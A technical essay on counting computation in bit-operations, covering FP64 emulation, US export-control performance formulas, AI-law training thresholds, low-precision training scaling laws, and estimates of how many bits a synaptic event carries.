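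Świrydowicz and colleagues calculate that FP8 emulation with 12 moduli could in theory be up to 9.4 times as fast as native FP64 on the B200, but this assumes one FP8 product for each modulus. With the 37 products that *Ozaki 2.5* counts, the limit is about 3 times, and the measured speedup was 1.85 times.

Dividing the B200's peak INT8 speed by its emulated FP64 speed gives an exchange rate of 36 INT8 operations per FP64 operation, including all overheads. The table compares this with the other possible rates.

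| Basis for the exchange rate | INT8 operations per FP64 operation |
|---|---|
| Linear weighting | 8 |
| Ozaki scheme II, products only | 14–16 |
| Ozaki scheme I, products only | 28–36 |
| Ozaki scheme II, measured on the B200 | 36 |
| Quadratic weighting by significand width | 44 |
| Quadratic weighting by storage width | 64 |
| Peak speeds of the B200 | 113 |

Quadratic weighting thus overstates how much narrow arithmetic a large FP64 matrix product needs, and linear weighting understates it. The B200's peak speeds mostly reflect how little of the chip Nvidia gave to FP64.

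These rates apply only to large matrices. With 1,024 rows and columns, emulation on the MI355X ran at a sixth of native speed, and it broke even only at about 4,096. Emulation also takes about three times as much memory. Many scientific programs would gain nothing from it at any size, since ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined do not spend most of their time on matrix multiplication. (They work for AMD, which plans to release a chip with fast native FP64 in 2027, so they have a commercial interest in the limits of emulation.)

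The accuracy of FP64 emulation with the Ozaki scheme depends on the range of the inputs. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two, between 2^−m and 2^m, and divided the matching rows of the other matrix by the same powers. This doesn't change the true product, and it didn't change the native FP64 result, but the emulated result became less accurate even at modest m and was badly wrong from about m = 34. The error arises because the Ozaki scheme converts each row into integers that share one exponent, while in FP64 every number has its own. An entry 2^30 times smaller than the largest in its row keeps only about 23 of its 53 bits, and one 2^54 times smaller is lost entirely.

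One advantage of emulation is that it gave identical results on all three chips, whereas their native FP64 results differed slightly. Integer sums involve no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result.

Nvidia already includes the method in cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, according to *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026). For its Rubin chip, Nvidia quotes 33 trillion native FP64 operations per second and 200 trillion with emulation, so "FP64 speed" is now ambiguous too, differing about sixfold depending on whether it includes emulation.

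### The exchange rate in US export law

The US Commerce Department restricts exports of AI chips according to their total processing performance (TPP). Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry for these chips, partly to make the calculation simpler. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of MACs per second × operand width in bits

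The factor of 2 in TPP converts MACs into the operations listed on data sheets, so TPP is peak speed times width, a linear weighting. If the two operands have different widths, TPP uses the larger one. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest score among them. TPP excludes speeds that rely on skipping zeros. Exporting a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China and a number of other countries requires a licence.

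The B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 4,500 trillion in FP8. Its TPP is 36,000 in both formats (2,250 × 16 and 4,500 × 8) because halving the width doubles the speed, as it often does on chips that share wiring between formats. The table also shows two other weightings.

| B200 format | Peak speed (trillions per second) | TPP | Speed × 1980s-style word-length factor | Speed × width² |
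|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 40 | 2,560 | 40 | 163,840 |
| FP16 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 1,125 | 576,000 |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 1,875 | 288,000 |
| FP6 | 4,500 | 27,000 | 1,781 | 162,000 |
| FP4 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 3,375 | 144,000 |

A chip's highest TPP score across number formats determines whether it meets the 4,800 threshold. The RTX 4090 scores only 2,643 in FP16 when it accumulates in FP32, but its INT8 score of 5,285 puts it over. Rubin scores 64,000 in FP16 and 140,000 in both FP8 and FP4, based on speeds reported by Tom's Hardware. Speeding up only the narrow formats can therefore push a chip over the threshold without making it any faster at 16 bits.

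A chip can't necessarily reach the same TPP at every width. At 64 bits per operation, the B200's score of 36,000 would correspond to 562 trillion FP64 operations per second, but the chip reaches 36 trillion natively and 127 trillion with emulation.

Applicants for an export licence have to add up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. The total for 1,000 B200s is 36 million. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirements to chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

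### The formula that TPP's predecessor used

The word-length factor in the table comes from composite theoretical performance (CTP), an export measure that suited the computers of the 1980s and stayed in use for computers until 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the calculation. It multiplies the rate of operations by:

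L = 1/3 + width/96

A 64-bit operation counts as 1, a 32-bit one as 2/3, a 16-bit one as 1/2 and an 8-bit one as about 0.42. Because of the fixed third, narrow operations lose much less credit than under TPP. Going from 64 bits to 8 divides an operation's weight by 2.4, compared with 8 under linear weighting and 64 under quadratic weighting. A chip that doubles its speed whenever the width halves would therefore score highest in its narrowest format. The B200 would score three times as high in FP4 as in FP16, whereas quadratic weighting would put FP16 ahead by a factor of four. (The full CTP formula also discounts additional processing units, which the table leaves out.)

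CTP was dropped partly because it gave narrow operations so much credit. By 2006, cheap processors had special instructions for short numbers, used in audio and video, and the Bureau of Industry and Security found that counting them could overstate a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more. It multiplies their rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long lists of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others.

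That measure suits simulations of weapons and aircraft but barely captures AI performance. Świrydowicz and colleagues give the B300, the processor in the GB300, a peak of 1.3 trillion FP64 operations per second, against 40 trillion for the B200. If both chips had the same processor weighting, the newer B300 would rate about a thirtieth as high as the B200. TPP brought narrow operations back into export law and weights them much closer to how fast AI chips run them.

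### Training thresholds don't adjust for width

Laws on AI models use a different measure, the total number of operations in training. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, defined as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Neither law weights operations by width, but they differ on integers. A training run in INT8 would count in full under the Californian definition, while the European one refers only to floating-point numbers.

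The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total operations used in training, and neither weights operations by width. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. The other uses the model's architecture to count operations, commonly approximated as six per parameter for each token of training data. This second estimate is the same whether the training runs in BF16 or FP4. Width affects the first only because chips have different peak speeds for different formats, and the calculation must use the speed for the format in use.

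A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to very different amounts of hardware. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 B200s at 40% of their peak speed:

| Format | Time to reach 10^25 operations | BOP in the multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 13 days | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| FP8 | 6.4 days | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| FP4 | 3.2 days | 8 × 10^25 |

With linear weighting, as in TPP, the developer would reach the threshold after the same amount of time in every format. With quadratic weighting, FP4 training could run four times as long as BF16 training before reaching it.

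Neither alternative is obviously better, because legislators use training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do, not for how much hardware its training used. If a run in FP8 produces as capable a model as a run with the same number of operations in BF16, the two should count equally. A discount for narrow operations would then let the developer train a more capable model without crossing the threshold. A discount makes sense only to the extent that narrower operations add less to the model's capability.

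## How much useful work does a neural network lose when its numbers get narrower?

A 4-bit multiplication takes about a sixteenth as many bit-operations as a 16-bit one, but its result is less accurate. To compare the two fairly, researchers train language models at different widths and measure how much each operation adds to what the model can do. At 8 bits, the models lose very little performance. By one estimate, a 4-bit operation does about three quarters of the useful work of a 16-bit one, so each bit-operation does about twelve times as much. It is less clear whether this holds for the largest models.

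### Lower precision as a smaller network

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters (weights), on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They rounded the weights, activations and key-value cache (stored results that let a model refer back to earlier tokens) to integers of 3 to 12 bits, separately and together.

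They started from the usual scaling law for language models:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are fitted constants. Kumar and colleagues found that a narrow network behaves like a wider one with fewer parameters, and replaced N with an effective parameter count:

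N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

The three P's are the widths of the weights, activations and cache, and each γ measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. Each bracket approaches 1 as the width grows, so extra bits eventually add almost nothing. With the published constants, including a small offset for each part, N_eff is 99% of N at 16 bits, 83% at 8 bits and 19% at 4 bits.

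Kumar and colleagues assume that training compute is proportional to N × D × P, which is linear weighting. For a given compute budget, the best width is then the one with the most effective parameters per bit of width. That ratio doesn't depend on the budget, so neither does the best width, which they estimate at 7 to 8 bits. Another set of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, trained in floating-point formats, had a similar optimum.

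With quadratic weighting, the best width would be the one with the most effective parameters per squared bit of width. With the same constants, the optimum moves from about 7 bits to between 5 and 6.

Kumar and colleagues stress that their constants depend on the set-up. They rounded numbers in the forward pass, where the network makes its predictions, but not in the backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights and accounts for about two thirds of the computation in training.

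### Useful work per bit-operation

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, fitted one multiplier for each width to give a network's effective parameter count. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, a parameter was worth 0.747 of a 16-bit one. A 4-bit network therefore needs 1/0.747 = 1.34 times as many parameters to match a 16-bit network.

Suppose the 16-bit network has a billion parameters and performs one MAC with each of them per token. Each MAC takes 16 × 16 = 256 BOP, for a total of 256 billion BOP per token. The matching 4-bit network performs 1.34 billion MACs at 16 BOP each, or 21.4 billion BOP. It therefore does 0.75 times as much useful work per MAC as the 16-bit network, but 12 times as much per bit-operation.

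The table shows the same calculation for the other multipliers. The last column uses the full bit-operation formula, which includes additions, for a layer that sums 576 products at a time.

| Width of weights and activations | Useful work per operation | With linear weighting | Per BOP, multiplications only | Per BOP, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8-bit | 0.857 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
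| 4-bit | 0.747 | 3.0 | 12 | 6.7 |
| 2-bit | 0.289 | 2.3 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 1-bit | 0.067 | 1.1 | 17 | 1.7 |

Frantar and colleagues likewise found no gain from widths below 4 bits under linear weighting. Under quadratic weighting, 2 bits still brings a gain, but it disappears when the count includes additions, so 4 bits is again the best width.

The two studies disagree about 4 bits. By Kumar and colleagues' constants, a 4-bit network needs about five times as many parameters as a 16-bit one, while the other study puts the factor at 1.34. 4-bit operations are worthwhile only if this factor is below 4 under linear weighting, or below 16 under quadratic weighting, so a factor of five would make them worthwhile only under quadratic weighting.

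Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues quantized the cache used by attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, while Frantar and colleagues left attention unquantized. Kumar and colleagues also gave all the activations in a matrix one shared scale, whereas MXFP4 and NVFP4 have a scale for each small block. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) also reports that a simpler law fits quantized training considerably better than Kumar and colleagues' law.

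### Training in 4 bits

Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, trained models with both passes in MXFP4. In their scaling law, narrow numbers in the forward pass reduce the effective number of parameters, and narrow numbers in the backward pass reduce the effective amount of training data. Their "BOPS" model for comparing formats makes speed inversely proportional to width, so it is linear weighting despite its name. By this measure, 4-bit training beat 8-bit training over a wide range of model sizes and amounts of data. They fitted the scaling law to models with only 30 to 200 million parameters.

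Nvidia has since tested 4-bit training at a much larger scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and an FP8 version for comparison. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 62.58% compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model. It did slightly better on mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and worse on coding (56.7% against 59.5%), though Nvidia suspects the coding gap may be noise.

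Formats of the same width can perform quite differently. In another of Nvidia's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens had about 1.5% higher loss in NVFP4 than in BF16, and about 2.5% higher loss in MXFP4 than in BF16. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens, and therefore 36% more multiplications, to match the NVFP4 model's loss, even though both formats take 16 BOP per multiplication.

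Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a still larger run. The model has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Training a BF16 copy from scratch would have been very expensive, so Nvidia switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The gap in loss between these copies and the NVFP4 run averaged less than 0.4%. This is a weaker test than comparing against a full BF16 run, because the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in NVFP4.

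*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports reducing the gap in smaller models from 0.94% to 0.59%.

A 1% gap in loss can represent a lot of computation. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, trained a 430-million-parameter model on 12.8 billion tokens. Its loss was 3.245 in BF16 and 3.280 with the best NVFP4 method, a difference of 1.07%. By their scaling law, a BF16 model with 20% fewer parameters would have matched the NVFP4 model's loss.

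### Does the penalty grow with scale?

In the laws described so far, a larger network or more data can always make up for narrow numbers. Kim and colleagues argue that part of the error remains no matter how long the network trains.

Their simplest example has a single weight with an ideal value of 1/4, in a format that allows only whole numbers. The best allowed value is 0. Training keeps a precise copy of the weight and rounds it each time the network runs. While the copy rounds to 0, each correction pushes it upward, until it reaches 1/2 and rounds to 1. One larger correction then pushes it back down. The network therefore uses 1 instead of 0 a quarter of the time, and further training doesn't help. Biased corrections in the backward pass can have a similar effect.

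Kim and colleagues therefore add two constant terms to the law:

loss = (A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

The ρ's shrink the effective parameters and data, while the ε's are permanent errors from the forward and backward passes. For NVFP4, ρ_N is 0.92 and the two errors add up to about 0.023, roughly two thirds of the gap in the 430-million-parameter model. When predicting the loss of larger models and longer runs, the new law had 1.6 to 11 times less squared error than Castro and colleagues' law.

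Permanent errors matter more as the rest of the loss shrinks. The table shows the size of a BF16 network that would reach the same loss on the same data, as a fraction of the narrow network's size, calculated from the fitted constants. MXFP8 is the 8-bit counterpart of MXFP4.

| Parameters and tokens | Format | Equivalent BF16 size | Useful work, linear weighting | Useful work per BOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
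| 430 million, 12.8 billion | NVFP4 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 13 |
| | MXFP8 | 0.97 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 4.3 billion, 128 billion | NVFP4 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 10 |
| | MXFP8 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 43 billion, 1.28 trillion | NVFP4 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| | MXFP8 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Under linear weighting, 8 bits overtakes 4 bits at the largest size. Under quadratic weighting, 4 bits remains ahead throughout, though its lead shrinks.

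Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using chip speeds. If NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 1.8 times as fast, the best format for the forward pass changes from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at around 10^20 operations. By about 5 × 10^22, MXFP8 is better for both the forward and backward passes. This contradicts Kumar and colleagues' finding that the best width doesn't depend on the compute budget, although they too found that it rises with the budget if the model's size is fixed in advance. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) similarly concludes that the most efficient width rises with the amount of training data.

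These predictions go far beyond the experiments. Kim and colleagues' largest run took about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, so the second switch is at 300 times that scale and the last rows of the table at 2,000 times. Nvidia's largest run gives some reason to doubt them. The gap just after switching to BF16 was 0.27% at 5 trillion tokens, 0.28% at 10 trillion and 0.25% at 16 trillion, so it didn't grow as training went on. But that model kept many of its layers in wider formats.

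Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyses a simplified kind of training with random rounding and finds that low precision need not impose a minimum error. In its model, the effect depends on where in the computation the rounding happens.

### Weights with only three values

Some language models use only the weights −1, 0 and +1. Three possible values carry log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits, so the models' developers call them 1.58-bit models. Multiplying by such a weight means adding the activation, subtracting it or skipping it. If the weight is stored in 2 bits and the activation in 8, a multiplication counts as 16 BOP, the same as multiplying two 4-bit numbers.

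*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) reports that a three-billion-parameter model of this kind slightly outperformed an ordinary one of the same size, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 9.91 compared with 10.04. Ma, Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter version on 4 trillion tokens and found it on par with leading full-precision models of similar size (*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, 2025).

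Frantar and colleagues' results are less favourable. With only the weights quantized, a parameter was worth 0.923 of a 16-bit one at 4 bits, 0.702 at 2 bits and 0.466 at 1 bit. A three-valued weight should then be worth between about half and 70% of a 16-bit one. Kumar and colleagues point out that the three-valued models also have a different architecture and training schedule, which may explain part of the difference. It is hard to tell how well a 16-bit network would do with the same changes.

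In both lines of research, weights tolerated narrow formats better than activations did. In Frantar and colleagues' tests, a parameter's worth was 0.466 when only the weights had 1 bit and 0.067 when the activations did too. Kumar and colleagues found that training often failed with 3-bit activations, whereas 3-bit weights caused no trouble. The coarser scales they used for activations may explain some of this difference.

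### Integers or floating point?

At equal width, whether an integer or floating-point format works better depends on how much the numbers in a block vary in size. If one number is much larger than the rest, it stretches the shared scale and leaves the others near zero, where floating-point values are more closely spaced. If the numbers are similar in size, integers waste fewer bit patterns because they are evenly spaced.

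*INT v.s. FP* (2025) measures this inequality by the crest factor, the largest value in a block divided by its typical (root-mean-square) value. In theory, an 8-bit integer format with a scale for every 32 numbers is more accurate than FP8 when the crest factor is below 7.55. The highest crest factor measured for blocks of that size was 4.26, so the integer format should always be more accurate. At 4 bits with blocks of 16, the threshold is 2.39, and about three quarters of the measurements fell below it. Applying a Hadamard transform first, which spreads a single large number over many, brought every measurement below that threshold.

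However, integers get their extra accuracy partly from more circuitry. Leaving aside the circuits for exponents, INT8 needs four times as many AND gates as E4M3, and INT4 needs four times as many as FP4, even though the formats in each pair have the same width.

### Rounding after training

Developers often train a model in 16 bits and then round its weights to fewer bits. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding does more harm to models trained on more data. By their fit, ten times as much training data makes the increase in loss from rounding about three times as large, and removing one more bit makes it about five times as large. Past a certain point, further training makes the rounded model worse. They suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the low bits may matter more in a heavily trained model than in a lightly trained one.

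Careful methods can avoid most of the loss in accuracy. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the NVFP4 version of a 120-billion-parameter model kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy across 36 benchmarks. Nvidia kept some parts of the model in wider number formats and trained the rounded model further to imitate the original. On a test of interactive work, the NVFP4 version produced 2.43 times as much output as the BF16 version in the same time. Linear weighting would predict a factor of 4, and quadratic weighting a factor of 16.

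### Where the low bits are necessary

Although most multiplications in a network can do without the low bits of 16- and 32-bit formats, training fails if every number is narrow. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run kept these parts wider:

| Part | Format |
|---|---|
| Linear layers in the first two and last eight blocks (16% of all linear layers) | BF16 |
| Attention, normalization, embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the output layer | BF16 or FP32 |
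| Results of 4-bit matrix multiplications | BF16 or FP32, after wider accumulation |
| Master weights, weight gradients and the optimizer's running averages | FP32 |

The master weights are the precise copy that training corrects. In that run the learning rate, which sets the rough size of each correction, peaked at 0.00045. The BF16 values on either side of 0.5 are about 0.498 and 0.504, so adding 0.00045 to a BF16 weight of 0.5 would round back to 0.5. Thousands of such corrections in a row could be lost this way, but FP32 would keep them. Even the three-valued model that Ma and colleagues trained had BF16 master weights.

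Gradients can be narrow if the rounding is random. FP4 has no values between 0 and 0.5, so ordinary rounding turns every 0.1 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 a fifth of the time, which gives the right average. Nvidia found this essential for the 12-billion-parameter model. But it also adds noise to each number. In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) found that stochastic rounding made the mean squared error about 2.6 times as large. Their alternative applies the randomness to the shared scales instead of the individual numbers, and its error is about 4% larger than with ordinary rounding.

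There was no such remedy for the wide layers. When Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4, the last few layers caused training to diverge, meaning that the loss grew instead of shrinking.

These exceptions greatly reduce the saving in bit-operations. If 16% of the multiplications in linear layers are 16 × 16 bits and the rest are 4 × 4, the average multiplication takes 54 BOP. That is 4.7 times fewer than in an all-BF16 network, whereas using 4 bits in every layer would take 16 times fewer. The BF16 layers account for three quarters of the mixed network's total.

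## How many bits does a synaptic event involve?

Engineers choose the bit widths in an artificial network, but researchers have to infer the brain's precision from measurements. Learning seems to set the strength of a synapse to a precision of up to 4 or 5 bits. But synapses respond so unreliably that a single synaptic event, the arrival of one spike, usually conveys only a fraction of a bit. An event can count as 1 to 64 BOP depending on how it is described, not including the addition.

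### The spike

The simplest models treat a spike as all or nothing, so they multiply a synapse's strength by 1 if a spike arrives and by 0 if it doesn't. This is why Carlsmith can count a synaptic event as a single addition.

A spike's timing can carry more than one bit. If the receiving neuron can tell in which short time slot a spike arrives, and q is the probability of a spike in each slot, the most information a spike can carry is:

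bits per spike = [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] / q

For a neuron that fires once a second on average, this gives 11.4 bits with one-millisecond slots and 8.1 bits with ten-millisecond slots. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this capacity the brain uses. Carlsmith notes that some sensory systems time spikes to within a millisecond, for example when barn owls locate a sound. But a neuron's spikes often vary when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. He guesses that the firing rate is enough in many contexts, but not all.

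Precise timing could also send a slowly changing value. *Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D converter* explores the idea that a neuron turns its smoothly varying input current into spikes, much as a digital recorder samples sound. Spike generation is about ten times as precise in time as the signals arriving through the dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's inputs. The receiving neuron could then recover a graded value by averaging several spikes.

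The timing of a synaptic event doesn't add bits to the multiplication, because a simulation can process each event in the time step when it happens. Timing may add to data traffic, since specifying one millisecond within a second takes 10 bits.

Spikes also vary in shape. Zbili and Debanne (2019), in *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission*, review evidence that a spike's height and width depend on the neuron's voltage before the spike, and that this changes the spike's effect at the synapse. If a synapse responded differently to each of four spike shapes, the spike would be a 2-bit operand.

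### How precisely synapses are set

Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs that stick out from a dendrite. Larger spines tend to have stronger synapses. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* confirms this in living animals. Researchers can therefore estimate a synapse's strength from the size of its spine.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) looked for synapses that should be equally strong. Sometimes one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and are exposed to the same activity in the receiving neuron, so a perfectly precise learning mechanism would make them the same size.

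The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The block contained 287 complete spines, including 10 usable pairs. Another seven pairs came from two other rats. The team measured how much the spines in each pair differed using the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median CV was 0.083, and large spines matched no better than small ones. Spines that shared an axon but not a dendrite were no more alike than random pairs, and their median CV was 0.39.

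The volumes of the spines' heads spanned a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many sizes would fit into this range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception. With a CV of 0.083, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before:

number of sizes = log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26

This corresponds to log₂(26) = 4.7 bits. Raising the threshold to 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

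Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block of tissue with a different method. They calculated a median CV of 0.12 from its 10 pairs alone, then sorted all the spines (288 by their count) into bins just wide enough that two spines in the same bin differed by no more than this. This gave 24 bins (standard error 5.4). Size would carry 4.6 bits if every bin were equally full, but some sizes are more common, which reduces the figure to 4.1 bits.

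The newer method is less sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from an older data set would raise its count of sizes from 24 to 25, but would raise the 2015 method's count to 39. The 2015 estimate would still rise only from 4.7 to 5.3 bits, because doubling the number of sizes adds one bit. The small sample is a bigger limitation, since both estimates rely on a few pairs from one region of the rat brain. The capacity may also vary, as *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that it rises in another part of the rat hippocampus after stimulation that strengthens synapses.

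Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, analysed published measurements from several mammals, including humans. They assumed a certain amount of random molecular fluctuation in each spine instead of comparing pairs. By their estimate, a spine's volume or surface area has 5 to 11 distinguishable values, or 2.3 to 3.5 bits. Its length and head diameter carry more, about 3 to 5 bits. But not every difference in shape affects strength. In Bartol and colleagues' pairs, neck lengths differed even when the heads matched.

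*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner et al., 2022) found evidence that learning may control only about one bit of a synapse's size. The study mapped 1,960 synapses between 334 neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. The sizes fitted a model with two overlapping groups, in which a typical large synapse had 4.5 times the volume of a typical small one. In 160 cases, exactly two synapses connected one neuron to another. The two usually belonged to the same group, but within the groups their sizes were not correlated. Learning might therefore determine only whether a synapse is small or large, with random fluctuations causing the remaining variation. About 77% of the synapses were in the small group, so the distinction carries about 0.8 bits.

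These results don't necessarily contradict the rat measurements. The rat pairs were within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, while the mouse pairs were typically 46 micrometres apart and could be on different branches. Local conditions on a dendrite might set the finer differences in size, in which case only close neighbours would match. The evidence for two distinct groups is fairly weak (p = 0.04), and the groups were no longer visible when Dorkenwald and colleagues included other types of cortical synapse.

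| Source | Tissue | Sample | Distinguishable sizes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat hippocampus | 17 pairs | 26 | 4.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Rat hippocampus (same block) | 10 pairs, 288 spines | 24 | 4.1–4.6 |
| Karbowski and Urban, volume and area | Several mammals | Published data | 5–11 | 2.3–3.5 |
| Dorkenwald and colleagues, matching part only | Mouse visual cortex | 160 pairs | 2 | 0.8 |

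Other estimates that Carlsmith lists range from 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse. Some of the lowest come from models of memory, which estimate how much information a network can retrieve from its synapses. In *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008), the retrievable information is well below 0.1 bits per synapse when the neuron gives only a yes-or-no response, and giving each synapse more possible strengths adds little.

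### What gets through in a single event

The size measurements show how precisely a synapse stores its strength, but its response to one spike is far less precise. A synapse passes on a spike by releasing vesicles, small packets of chemical transmitter, and often a spike triggers no release.

The effective bits of a noisy signal are the number of bits it can carry:

effective bits = ½ × log₂(1 + SNR)

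SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, here the squared average response divided by the noise variance, or 1/CV². The formula is exact only when signal and noise are both normally distributed, so it is a rough guide for a single release.

Bartol and colleagues model release as a series of coin flips. If each spike has a probability p of causing a release, the number of releases after n spikes has a CV of:

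CV = √[(1 − p) / (n × p)]

With a release probability of 0.2, the response to a single spike has a CV of 2. The SNR is then 1/4, and the response carries ½ × log₂(1.25) = 0.16 effective bits. The table's last two columns show how many spikes the synapse would need to average over to match the precision of the spine sizes, a CV of 0.083.

| Release probability | Effective bits, one spike | Effective bits, 100 spikes | Spikes for a CV of 0.083 | Time at one spike per second |
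|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 1,306 | 22 minutes |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 581 | 10 minutes |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 145 | 2.4 minutes |

Once the SNR is well above 1, each extra bit takes four times as many spikes. A CV of 0.083 gives 3.6 effective bits, less than the 4.7 from spine sizes, because the formula uses the same noise at every strength. In spines, the variation is proportional to size, so small sizes can be closer together and still be distinguishable.

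If releases never happen without a spike, one synaptic event gives the receiving neuron at most 0.05, 0.11 or 0.32 bits of information about whether a spike arrived, for the three release probabilities in the table.

A synapse can have a more precise size than its signals. Bartol and colleagues suggest that this is because the spine averages its activity over time. An enzyme involved in changing the spine's size responds to calcium accumulated over minutes to hours, which is about the averaging time their calculation requires.

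Reliability varies between synapses and between species. *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release* (Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues, 2016) compares one type of cortical connection in humans and rats. Each active zone, the part of a synapse where vesicles are released, had 6.2 release sites on average in humans and 1.6 in rats. If every site worked independently with a release probability of 0.2, a single spike would carry about 0.7 effective bits in humans and 0.2 in rats. *Structural Properties of Synaptic Transmission and Temporal Dynamics* reports that even within one layer of the adult rat cortex, connections differ greatly in how often transmission fails and how much the responses vary.

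### The neuron's total

A neuron adds up the signals from its 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which averages out much of their noise. If 1,000 spikes arrived together, each with a release probability of 0.2, they would cause 200 releases on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. The total would have an SNR of 250, or 4 effective bits, compared with 0.16 bits for one event.

Usually far fewer spikes arrive together. At the average firing rates Carlsmith uses, 2 to 200 spikes reach a neuron within 20 milliseconds, roughly how long a synapse's response lasts in one of the models he cites. Release noise alone would then limit the total to 0.3 to 2.8 effective bits. A neuron could achieve more effective bits during a burst of input or by averaging for longer. Carlsmith also cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who doubted that the resolution of a neuron's voltage exceeds 6 to 7 bits.

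A digital simulation may still need a wider accumulator. Adding 1,000 5-bit numbers can take 15 bits, and rounding the total too coarsely could erase small inputs, as it would in the simulated neuron near −70 millivolts. Noise can reduce this problem, as stochastic rounding does, because a small input still changes the probability that the total reaches the next level.

### Counting an event in bit-operations

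The table gives several ways to describe an event. The last column uses the full bit-operation formula for a neuron with 1,000 inputs.

| Description of the event | Operand widths | BOP, multiplication only | BOP, with addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike reaches a synapse with two possible strengths | 1 × 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Spike reaches a synapse with about 26 strengths | 1 × 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Coarse firing rate times coarse strength | 4 × 4 | 16 | 34 |
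| 8-bit multiplication | 8 × 8 | 64 | 90 |
| FP32 multiplication, counted by storage width | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1,098 |

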